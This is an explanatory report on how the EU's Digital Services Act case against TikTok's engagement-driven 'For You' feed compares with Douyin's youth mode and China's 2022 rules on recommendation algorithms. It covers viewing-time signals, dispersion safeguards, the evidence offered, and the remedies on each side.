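TikTok replied that accounts of under-18s are private by default and that younger teenagers' videos can't appear in the feed, according to Hiru News' *EU charges TikTok over child online safety violations*. Neither claim contradicts the Commission's description, which concerns minors who switch to a public account and the 16- and 17-year-olds whose videos TikTok recommends. The two sides disagree about how much teenagers should be allowed to opt into.

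### The rabbit hole findings

A senior EU official told reporters that the findings of 6 November 2026 were about the algorithm itself, while February's had focused on features like notifications, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described the November findings as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. Whether it was the first depends on how narrowly the category is defined, since American states had been suing TikTok over its design for two years.

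The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, even if each video is acceptable by itself. The tests with automated accounts are good evidence that the feed responds to interaction this way, but they can't show how many people are harmed.

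According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes TikTok did not adequately assess the risk that its use of signals such as watching and liking could draw people into rabbit holes. The Commission says repeated exposure can increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

It criticises two of TikTok's safeguards. The measures meant to diversify recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. The "Not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to explicit requests to see less of something.

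"More weight" could describe the effect of a single action or the total effect of many. Suppose finishing a sad video adds one point to the system's estimate of a user's interest, and pressing "Not interested" subtracts three. If a user finishes five sad videos for each one they reject, the estimate still rises by two points for every six videos, even though one press outweighs one viewing. This would reconcile the Commission's finding with Kaplan and colleagues' test, in which the button worked well for accounts that pressed it on every video about a topic. Few people are that consistent, especially about a topic that both upsets them and holds their attention.

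The published summaries don't include the tests or internal figures behind these findings. The Commission has probably seen better evidence than any outside researcher has, but nobody else can yet judge how strong it is.

### What disabling viewing time would mean

The Commission says TikTok needs to change the feed's design. According to the Society for Computers & Law, its examples are disabling viewing time as a signal, giving more weight to what people say they want, improving user controls and testing the algorithm at regular intervals. These are suggestions at this stage, and TikTok could propose other changes.

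None of the published accounts defines "disabling viewing time", and the system uses viewing time in several places. The narrowest change would remove the play-time term from the ranking score. In the earlier worked example, the longer story scored 3.16 and the joke 2.30. Without the points for expected play time and for the chance of a play, which also depends on seconds watched, the joke ranks higher, with 0.65 to the story's 0.26.

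With this change alone, the model could still use viewing history in its other predictions. If someone has watched twenty videos about heartbreak to the end, that history may be the best evidence that they will like the next one. The feed could therefore keep narrowing even if the ranking score were based only on likes and comments.

A broader change would also remove viewing time from the model's inputs and training labels. The system would then have learned almost nothing from the Wall Street Journal's account kentucky_96, where interest in sadness was expressed only through pausing and rewatching. It would also learn almost nothing from a depressed teenager who watches without pressing anything.

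It would also take away the easiest way to reject a video, which is to swipe past it quickly. A quick swipe counts only as a short viewing time, so users would have to press a button to show their dislike. Personalisation would take longer for everyone, including people who use the feed to find recipes, because users like far fewer videos than they watch.

Using other signals isn't necessarily better for users, because ranking by comments can favour provocative videos. Giving more weight to explicit preferences avoids part of this problem, and in Milli and colleagues' Twitter experiment it reduced the amount of angry content in the feed. But people have to state their preferences, or TikTok has to predict them from behaviour, which could mean relying on viewing time again.

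The suggestions also do not address the company's own metrics. TikTok could drop viewing time from the ranking and still choose the weights for likes and shares by testing which weights keep people in the app longest. Regular testing would counter this only if the tests measured repeated exposure and TikTok acted on the results.

### Concentrated Content and dispersion

TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they "distort our platform's architecture", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It did not specify in its published statement what the Commission had got wrong about the architecture.

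*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment report, the fullest account of the company's safeguards. In the report, TikTok accepts much of the Commission's premise. It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that some material can harm wellbeing when viewed repeatedly, even if every video follows the rules. TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content".

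TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that the company allows but considers potentially harmful when seen repeatedly. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. It says the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so the limit can change without outsiders knowing.

The missing limit matters because dispersion can prevent runs of similar videos and still leave sadness as a major theme of the evening. If dispersion allows one sad video in every five, a person who watches 200 videos in an evening never sees two sad ones in a row but still sees 40. If it allows one in twenty, the person sees ten. In Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts, one topic similarly dominated the feed without coming in long runs.

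Dispersion also depends on how TikTok defines a theme. If it treats breakups, loneliness and grief as three themes, each can stay under its limit while together they fill much of the feed.

TikTok then rates the danger. Its report puts Concentrated Content in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use and social comparison. For minors the category also covers dangerous challenges and some risks from posting videos and interacting with other users. The whole category gets one set of ratings:

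| Rating | TikTok's assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

Isola objects that a reader can't tell from these ratings how TikTok assessed rabbit holes. A large fall in deadly challenges and no change in repeated sad videos could produce the same final "Medium" rating as a small improvement in both. TikTok discusses minors and adults separately in the text, but the ratings still cover both groups. TikTok also provides little information on what the feed shows people after they first watch a video on a sensitive theme, including whether later videos are more extreme or keep them watching longer.

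### Why removals and adoption are the wrong measures

TikTok supports its "Medium" rating partly by citing how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies only to videos that TikTok allows. It may be valuable for moderators to remove twice as many videos about self-harm, but the removal count doesn't measure whether a user is still getting a fifth permitted video about despair.

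She makes a similar objection to the evidence for TikTok's user controls, which is based on how many people adopt them. Adoption is evidence that people can find a control, and a control that nobody uses can't help much. But if a million people press "Not interested" and their feeds stay the same, the control has failed despite its high adoption. Adoption can even rise because controls don't work, if people who keep getting unwanted videos try one after another.

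For Isola, the right test is whether the safeguards reduce how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful through repetition. TikTok could measure this with its usual A/B tests, by switching dispersion off for a small random group of adults and comparing the share of people in each group who had more than 40 sad videos among their last 200. The average number of sad videos per user would be a poor measure because most people see few of them, so the average would hide the extreme feeds. Turning off a safeguard raises an ethical problem, which TikTok could avoid by comparing the current limit with a stricter one.

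TikTok has since published its 2026 risk assessment, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, list TikTok among the companies that changed their metrics in ways that make it difficult to compare one year with another.

The DSA also requires an independent audit. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not assess the safeguards for minors, the transparency duties or the tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators were already investigating those areas. Auditors of several companies took the same position, saying that regulators had more detailed information. This is understandable for one year, but the TikTok investigation has lasted nearly three. During that time the public has had neither a full audit nor the Commission's evidence on the areas in dispute.

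### What "preliminary" means

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the Commission makes before it has heard the company's full defence. According to IT-Online, TikTok can then examine the documents in the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still holds its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on how serious the breach is, how long it lasted and whether it is a repeat.

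TikTok could instead offer commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite and advertising, or challenge a final decision in the EU's courts. The law sets no deadline for the Commission to finish. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir still described the findings on TikTok as preliminary.

In May 2026, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). It addressed Temu's safeguards only later, in separate preliminary findings. A poor risk assessment can therefore be a breach on its own. In TikTok's case, the Commission could rule that the company failed to examine rabbit holes properly without first proving that the feed had harmed anyone or that disabling viewing time would help.

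### Whether a regulator should decide a feed's design

Martin reports that a Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. That aim is broader than removing illegal videos, and people disagree about whether the DSA is a good tool for it.

The argument in favour is that reviewing videos one at a time can't prevent harm from repetition. If moderators find each video acceptable on its own, only the company that chooses the sequence can stop a user from being shown a fifth or a fiftieth like it. A University of Luxembourg commentary, *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), also defends scrutiny of design as a way to protect fundamental rights. It appeared after the February findings, when the EU was trying to simplify its digital laws to help businesses compete, and argues that digital regulation should not be reduced to economic efficiency.

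One objection concerns free speech. Cyprus Mail reports American complaints of censorship and threats of tariffs over the EU's enforcement against technology companies. Videos about mental health are legal, and some help people, as they helped Amy Russell recognise her ADHD. The strength of this objection depends on the remedy. Dispersion requires somebody to decide which lawful themes people should see less often. The Commission's most drastic suggestion, a rule against using viewing time to recommend videos, involves the least judgement about content because it applies equally to every subject.

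Another objection is that the law is too vague. A company can't tell from Article 35 whether ranking by viewing time is legal, or how many sad videos in an evening are too many. It finds out when the Commission objects, which took more than two and a half years in this case.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, supports the Commission's case but, much like its critics, argues that the DSA relies on companies' own reports and leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without clear standards. She wants binding design rules that would require companies to provide specific evidence that their products are safe, base feeds on preferences that people express, and end infinite scroll and autoplay. Such rules would be easier to enforce, but they would fix one design in law before anyone has shown publicly that it works better on an app like TikTok.

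Isola expects the planned Digital Fairness Act to require controls that let users switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Straits Times reports that Brussels also plans to ban children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. Dittmer regards bans as a quick fix that regulates children instead of companies. A ban would also not protect the vulnerable adults whom the Commission's findings cover.

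Germany and Austria want to go further, and on 18 November they announced an attempt to bring TikTok's European business under European ownership. Leerssen reports that Wolfram Weimer, Germany's culture minister, spoke of a consortium that could invest about €25 billion and hoped to buy 75% to 80% of the shares. TikTok called the plan "nonsense". The EU has no law like the American one that could force a sale.

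Mediafax's *Germania și Austria fac presiuni pentru ca TikTok să fie controlat* reports that Weimer and his Austrian counterpart argue that regulation doesn't settle who controls the platform. Their main concerns are security, access to data and control of the algorithm. TikTok answers that they are ignoring the European laws it already has to follow, including the DSA, and its own €12 billion data-security programme. A European owner could still rank videos by viewing time, and would then face the same duties under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

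## Douyin's youth mode and China's rules on recommendation algorithms

Douyin has had a compulsory mode for some children since September 2021, which people often cite as proof that ByteDance gives Chinese children a healthier TikTok. China has also regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. The mode and the rules limit how long some children watch and what they can see, but they do much less to change how Douyin ranks videos.

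### What youth mode does

ByteDance announced the compulsory version of Douyin's youth mode on 18 September 2021. According to the BBC's *China: Children given daily time limit on Douyin*, it covers users under 14 whose real names Douyin has authenticated. They can use the app for 40 minutes a day, only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Douyin also added science experiments, museum exhibitions and historical explainers for them.

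Sixth Tone's *Douyin, China's TikTok, Limits Young Users to 40 Minutes a Day* reports that these users enter youth mode automatically when they open the app. They cannot leave it on their own, according to RADII's *TikTok Maker ByteDance Limits Screen Time for Young Users* (2021). Some of the features had existed since 2018, but Fox Business' *TikTok maker caps screen time for youths in China* notes that they were optional. Kuaishou offered the same time limits in 2021 but made them optional.

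Youth mode's restrictions depend on children being registered under their real names. A ten-year-old who watches on a parent's account gets the adult feed with no time limit. ByteDance asked parents to register children as themselves, and Feng reports that it suggested parents help them with authentication. The compulsory mode did not cover users aged 14 to 17.

### The 2022 provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued the rules on recommendation algorithms. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to services in mainland China, so they cover Douyin but not TikTok. DigiChina published an English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

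Article 8 comes closest to regulating the ranking objective. It requires companies to check their models, data and results regularly, and it bans models that break the law or violate ethics, for example by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. But it doesn't define addiction or name any quantity that a company may not maximise. Suppose Douyin chooses a set of weights because test users opened the app on more days with them. Article 8 gives no way to decide whether this induces addiction, as a regulator could claim, or whether people came back because the videos were better, as Douyin could answer.

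Article 17 requires companies to let every user opt out of personalisation, through either a version of the service that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendations off. TikTok provides a similar option in the EU, but few people use it.

Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that a company uses to target them. This right may have little effect on Douyin. Liu Chang, a Douyin algorithm engineer, told Securities Times in April 2025 that the app hardly relies on tags for users or videos, because its neural networks directly predict how each user will react to each video. If so, a user's interest in weight loss is spread across the numbers in their embedding and the list of videos they recently watched, and there may be no tag to delete. The same problem weakens Article 10, which forbids companies to record harmful keywords as a user's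 interests.

Under Article 18, companies must develop modes and services suited to minors. They must not recommend material that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits, and they must not use recommendations to draw minors into internet addiction.

Article 12 encourages, but does not require, companies to make their ranking rules easier to understand and to break up repetitive feeds. The methods it suggests are removing duplicates and scattering, which TikTok calls dispersion. DigiChina translates the first as "content de-weighting", which sounds like a change to the ranking weights, but the official Chinese text uses 去重, the usual term for removing duplicates.

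### Filing an algorithm

Under Article 24, companies whose recommenders can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the regulator within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and the description the company plans to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register the filing and issue a number, which the company must display. The service can already be running by then, so filing is more like registration than a licence.

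Companies have ten working days to report changes to the information they file under Article 24, which does not expressly include ranking weights, A/B test metrics or the synchronisation interval. A system that transfers embeddings every minute would do so about 20,000 times in two weeks without changing any of this information. The regulator can learn more through security assessments, in which companies must provide technical support and data, but the provisions don't require it to publish the results.

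Breaking Article 8, 17 or 24 can bring a warning and an order to fix the problem, unless another law sets a different penalty. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the fine is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The authorities must also order a temporary halt to information updates, which would hurt a feed that depends on new videos far more than the fine. These penalties don't cover Article 18, which sets out the duties towards minors. The provisions leave breaches of those duties to other laws.

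### Rules on minors since 2024

One of those laws is a set of regulations on protecting minors online, in force since 1 January 2024. At a briefing republished by the Zhengzhou government, officials said companies must promptly change any content, functions or rules that could make minors addicted. Companies must also provide a minors' mode and publish a yearly report on their work against addiction. "Rules" could be read to include ranking weights, which would make the duty to change them broader than a time limit. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's internet addiction regulation could erode the user base of Big Tech* expected little short-term effect on the large platforms.

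The regulator then turned to whole phones. A time limit in one app has an obvious weakness, since a child who gets 40 minutes each on Douyin, Kuaishou and a third app can watch for two hours. The draft published as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Development of Minor Mode on the Mobile Internet* (2023) therefore proposed a single switch that would put the phone, its apps and its app store into a minors' mode together, with these defaults:

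| Age | Total phone use a day | Content to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 40 minutes | Children's songs and early learning, played as audio |
| 3 to 8 | 40 minutes | Early learning, hobbies and general education |
| 8 to 12 | 1 hour | General education, popular science, life skills, positive entertainment, suitable news |
| 12 to 16 | 1 hour | The same, plus school subjects |
| 16 to 18 | 2 hours | Healthy and positive information suited to the age group |

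The draft also called for a reminder to rest after 30 minutes of continuous use and a ban on service between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The limits would not apply to emergency calls, registered educational services or apps that parents had exempted. Only a parent could switch the mode off.

The regulator issued the final guidance on 15 November 2024 and described it in softer terms. In a Q&A published with a Xinhua report (新华社, 2024), an official said the recommended times are default settings that parents can change, and the limits are not mandatory. The phone counts total use across all apps, and apps prioritize videos for the child's age group. Children can still search the rest of the approved pool.

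The hours in the table come from the draft, and those in the final guidance may differ. Neither Xinhua nor Jiang (2024), in *Regulator issues guideline to create a safer online world for minors*, reports the final hours for each age group.

A national standards committee adopted technical requirements on 2 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the end of that month, Honor, OPPO, Vivo, Xiaomi, and platforms including Douyin and WeChat published user manuals for the new mode. MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025) lists Douyin among the participants but gives no time limits for it. The 40-minute limit from 2021 is therefore the latest confirmed figure for Douyin users under 14. For users aged 14 to 17, the phone's defaults apply if someone turns the mode on.

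The rules of 2026 are mostly about content and data. Fang, Wu and Yang (2026), researchers at Beijing Normal University, describe a January measure that defines types of information that may harm minors and addresses the risk that recommenders and generative AI will spread it. In February, two government bodies called for reasonable time limits and more good videos in minors' modes. Companies that process minors' personal data must also report a yearly compliance audit, with the first reports due by the end of January 2026. The law firm Han Kun (2026) points out that this requirement applies however many users a company has. Such an audit could examine whether Douyin may use a child's viewing history, but not whether the resulting feed is good for the child.

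### The algorithm campaign and Douyin's response

The campaign that led Douyin to publish its ranking formula ran from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, according to *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The campaign targeted recommendations for all users, not just children.

The most concrete change for Douyin's users was a content-preference tool. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that it shows people what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, introduced a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. Dou doesn't explain how lowering a preference affects Douyin's recommender. The system might lower the scores of videos on that topic, remove them from the candidates, or only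 add one more signal to the model's inputs, which a few finished videos could soon outweigh.

An official at the regulator said in May 2025 that some features were ineffective and the quality of recommended content was low, so feeds still fell short of public expectations. The official promised regular inspections.

Liu Chang said Douyin was already working against filter bubbles by spreading similar videos apart, limiting how often they appear, drawing videos from several of a user's interests and supporting niche interests. ByteDance's Trinity system does some of this, though its engineers judged it by active days and watch time as well as variety. Securities Times also reported that observers saw some platforms' disclosures as disguised publicity, because the companies described improvements without revealing their core rules or allowing third-party checks. Yang Yong, an investment manager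 interviewed for the article, questioned how far a platform would go to reduce filter bubbles if they were rooted in its business model.

That criticism applies fairly well to ByteDance's next disclosure. In April 2026 the company attached a "social value report" on Douyin's algorithm to its annual responsibility report. According to *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告,首次附刊《抖音算法社会价值报告》* (心月, 2026), the attached report consists of eight cases in which the algorithm did good, such as by spreading scientific knowledge. Because ByteDance selected these cases for their positive value, they cannot show how often its feed does harm.

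### Which part of the system each rule changes

| Rule | What it changes | Effect on the ranking weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40-minute limit and night-time block | Time available | None |
| Approved pool for minors | Videos that the system can rank | None |
| Article 8, ban on inducing addiction | Potentially the objective itself | Unclear, because it sets no test |
| Article 17 and the preference tool | User controls | None required |
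| Article 18 and the 2026 content types | Videos that minors may be shown | None required |
| Article 24, filing | What the regulator knows | None |
| 2024 duty to change addictive "rules" | Potentially weights for minors | Depends on how officials read it |

A time limit, like the one in the Alabama settlement, does not change the ranking objective. If Douyin uses the same weights for a child's feed as for an adult's, it still ranks the same videos first. The BBC and Sixth Tone mention no separate weights for youth mode in their reports on its launch.

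The 40 minutes allowed in youth mode are also long enough for a feed to narrow. After 36 minutes, the feed of the Wall Street Journal's account kentucky_96 consisted almost entirely of videos about sadness or depression. Youth mode has to prevent this through its pool of approved videos. If the pool contains no videos about despair, none can be recommended, whatever the child lingers on. The time limit is meant to keep children from watching too many harmless videos, which the pool can't do.

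A heavy user who would otherwise watch for three hours a day loses more than three quarters of that time under the 40-minute limit. Because the child watches fewer videos each day, the limit also weakens the feedback loop between recommendations and interests. ByteDance can still gain by making the feed more compelling to light users. A child who watches for 25 minutes on 18 days a month spends 450 minutes in the app, but could spend 1,200 minutes within the rules by watching for 40 minutes every day.

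None of these rules, as described in the published accounts, limits how often Douyin may update its model.

### Evidence on use and effects

The best available figures come from a 2025 survey that Fang and colleagues analysed. It asked minors how often they used a minors' mode:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 9.7% |
| Often | 14.2% |
| Sometimes | 12.8% |
| Occasionally | 14.9% |
| Never, or don't know of it | 48.3% |

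Fewer than a quarter used a youth mode regularly, and only 27% of parents said they often turned it on for their children. These answers cover all platforms and all minors, including teenagers for whom Douyin's mode is optional, so the share among Douyin's under-14s could be much higher. But Douyin was the second most used app in the survey after WeChat, so the low figures are probably not all due to other apps.

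Fang and colleagues blame weak enforcement and dull content. Most platforms still identify minors mainly by the age users enter and a phone number. Children get around the limits with guest access, second accounts and borrowed devices, though the researchers give no figure for how many watch on an adult's account. The approved pools contain a lot of popular science and lessons, while most children go online to be entertained and to talk to friends. Some platforms improve their pools only during school holidays. The researchers also think companies have little reason to invest in a mode that earns them almost nothing.

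They are more positive about time limits, and present the survey's finding that 86% of minors spent less than three hours a day online as a sign that the limits work. The finding doesn't show that the limits work, because there is no comparison with children who had no limits, and about half of the respondents had never used the mode or didn't know of it.

They also cite Douyin's removal of more than 430,000 videos during a summer 2025 campaign to protect minors. The removals show effort, but the total doesn't measure what children were still shown. Liu Xiaochun (2025), a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes that people still question whether minors' modes work.

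The closest thing to a controlled study is Zhejian Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, which estimated the effects of the strict gaming limits China introduced in 2021, weeks before Douyin's youth mode became compulsory. Minors' internet use fell, but the estimated effects on short-video viewing were close to zero. The share who watched short videos at all rose by about 3 percentage points, and the share who watched daily fell by about 2. Because the two policies began so close together, these estimates might have reflected any large fall in the number of children watching short videos. However, the study doesn't give separate results for Douyin or its under-14s, and a child who went from two hours a day to 40 minutes would still count as a daily viewer.

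No independent evaluation of Douyin's youth mode appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the mode reduces children's viewing or moves it to a parent's phone. A useful study would compare the total screen time, sleep and use of other people's accounts of children just under 14 and just over 14.

### A healthier TikTok?

The common claim that Douyin restricts children more than TikTok does is accurate for one group. A 12-year-old registered on Douyin under their own name gets a much more restricted app than a 13-year-old on TikTok, the youngest age TikTok officially allows on its ordinary service. But a Chinese 15-year-old can use the ordinary Douyin feed unless somebody turns on a restricted mode, and so can a 12-year-old using a parent's login. That feed ranks videos with the same form of formula as TikTok's. Chinese regulators are also responsible for much of the difference,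 because they had been pressing video apps about children's screen time for years before ByteDance made the limits compulsory.

The Chinese government's aims go beyond health. Article 6 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", and Article 11 requires them to display such material prominently on main screens and in lists of popular searches. Both articles apply to adults' feeds too. Article 14 forbids companies to suppress information or manipulate rankings to influence public opinion. Together, these articles bar a company from skewing the feed for its own purposes but require it to favour state-approved values.

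The 2023 draft was more explicit about content for children, saying that the approved pool should promote core socialist values and revolutionary culture, and cultivate patriotism and good habits. An approved list can exclude political criticism as easily as videos about self-harm, and a parent or researcher who sees only the approved videos could not tell how much of each is missing. Li (2023) reports in *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?* that some critics saw the draft as a way to limit young people's access to information.

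Fang and colleagues want the next version of youth mode to be more personalised. They propose that AI estimate each child's age, understanding and interests from viewing history and other behaviour, then gradually move recommendations from entertainment towards science, culture and creative work. This might make the mode less dull and lead more children to use it. It would also give the recommender an explicit goal of changing what children want to watch, a goal absent from Douyin's published ranking formula.
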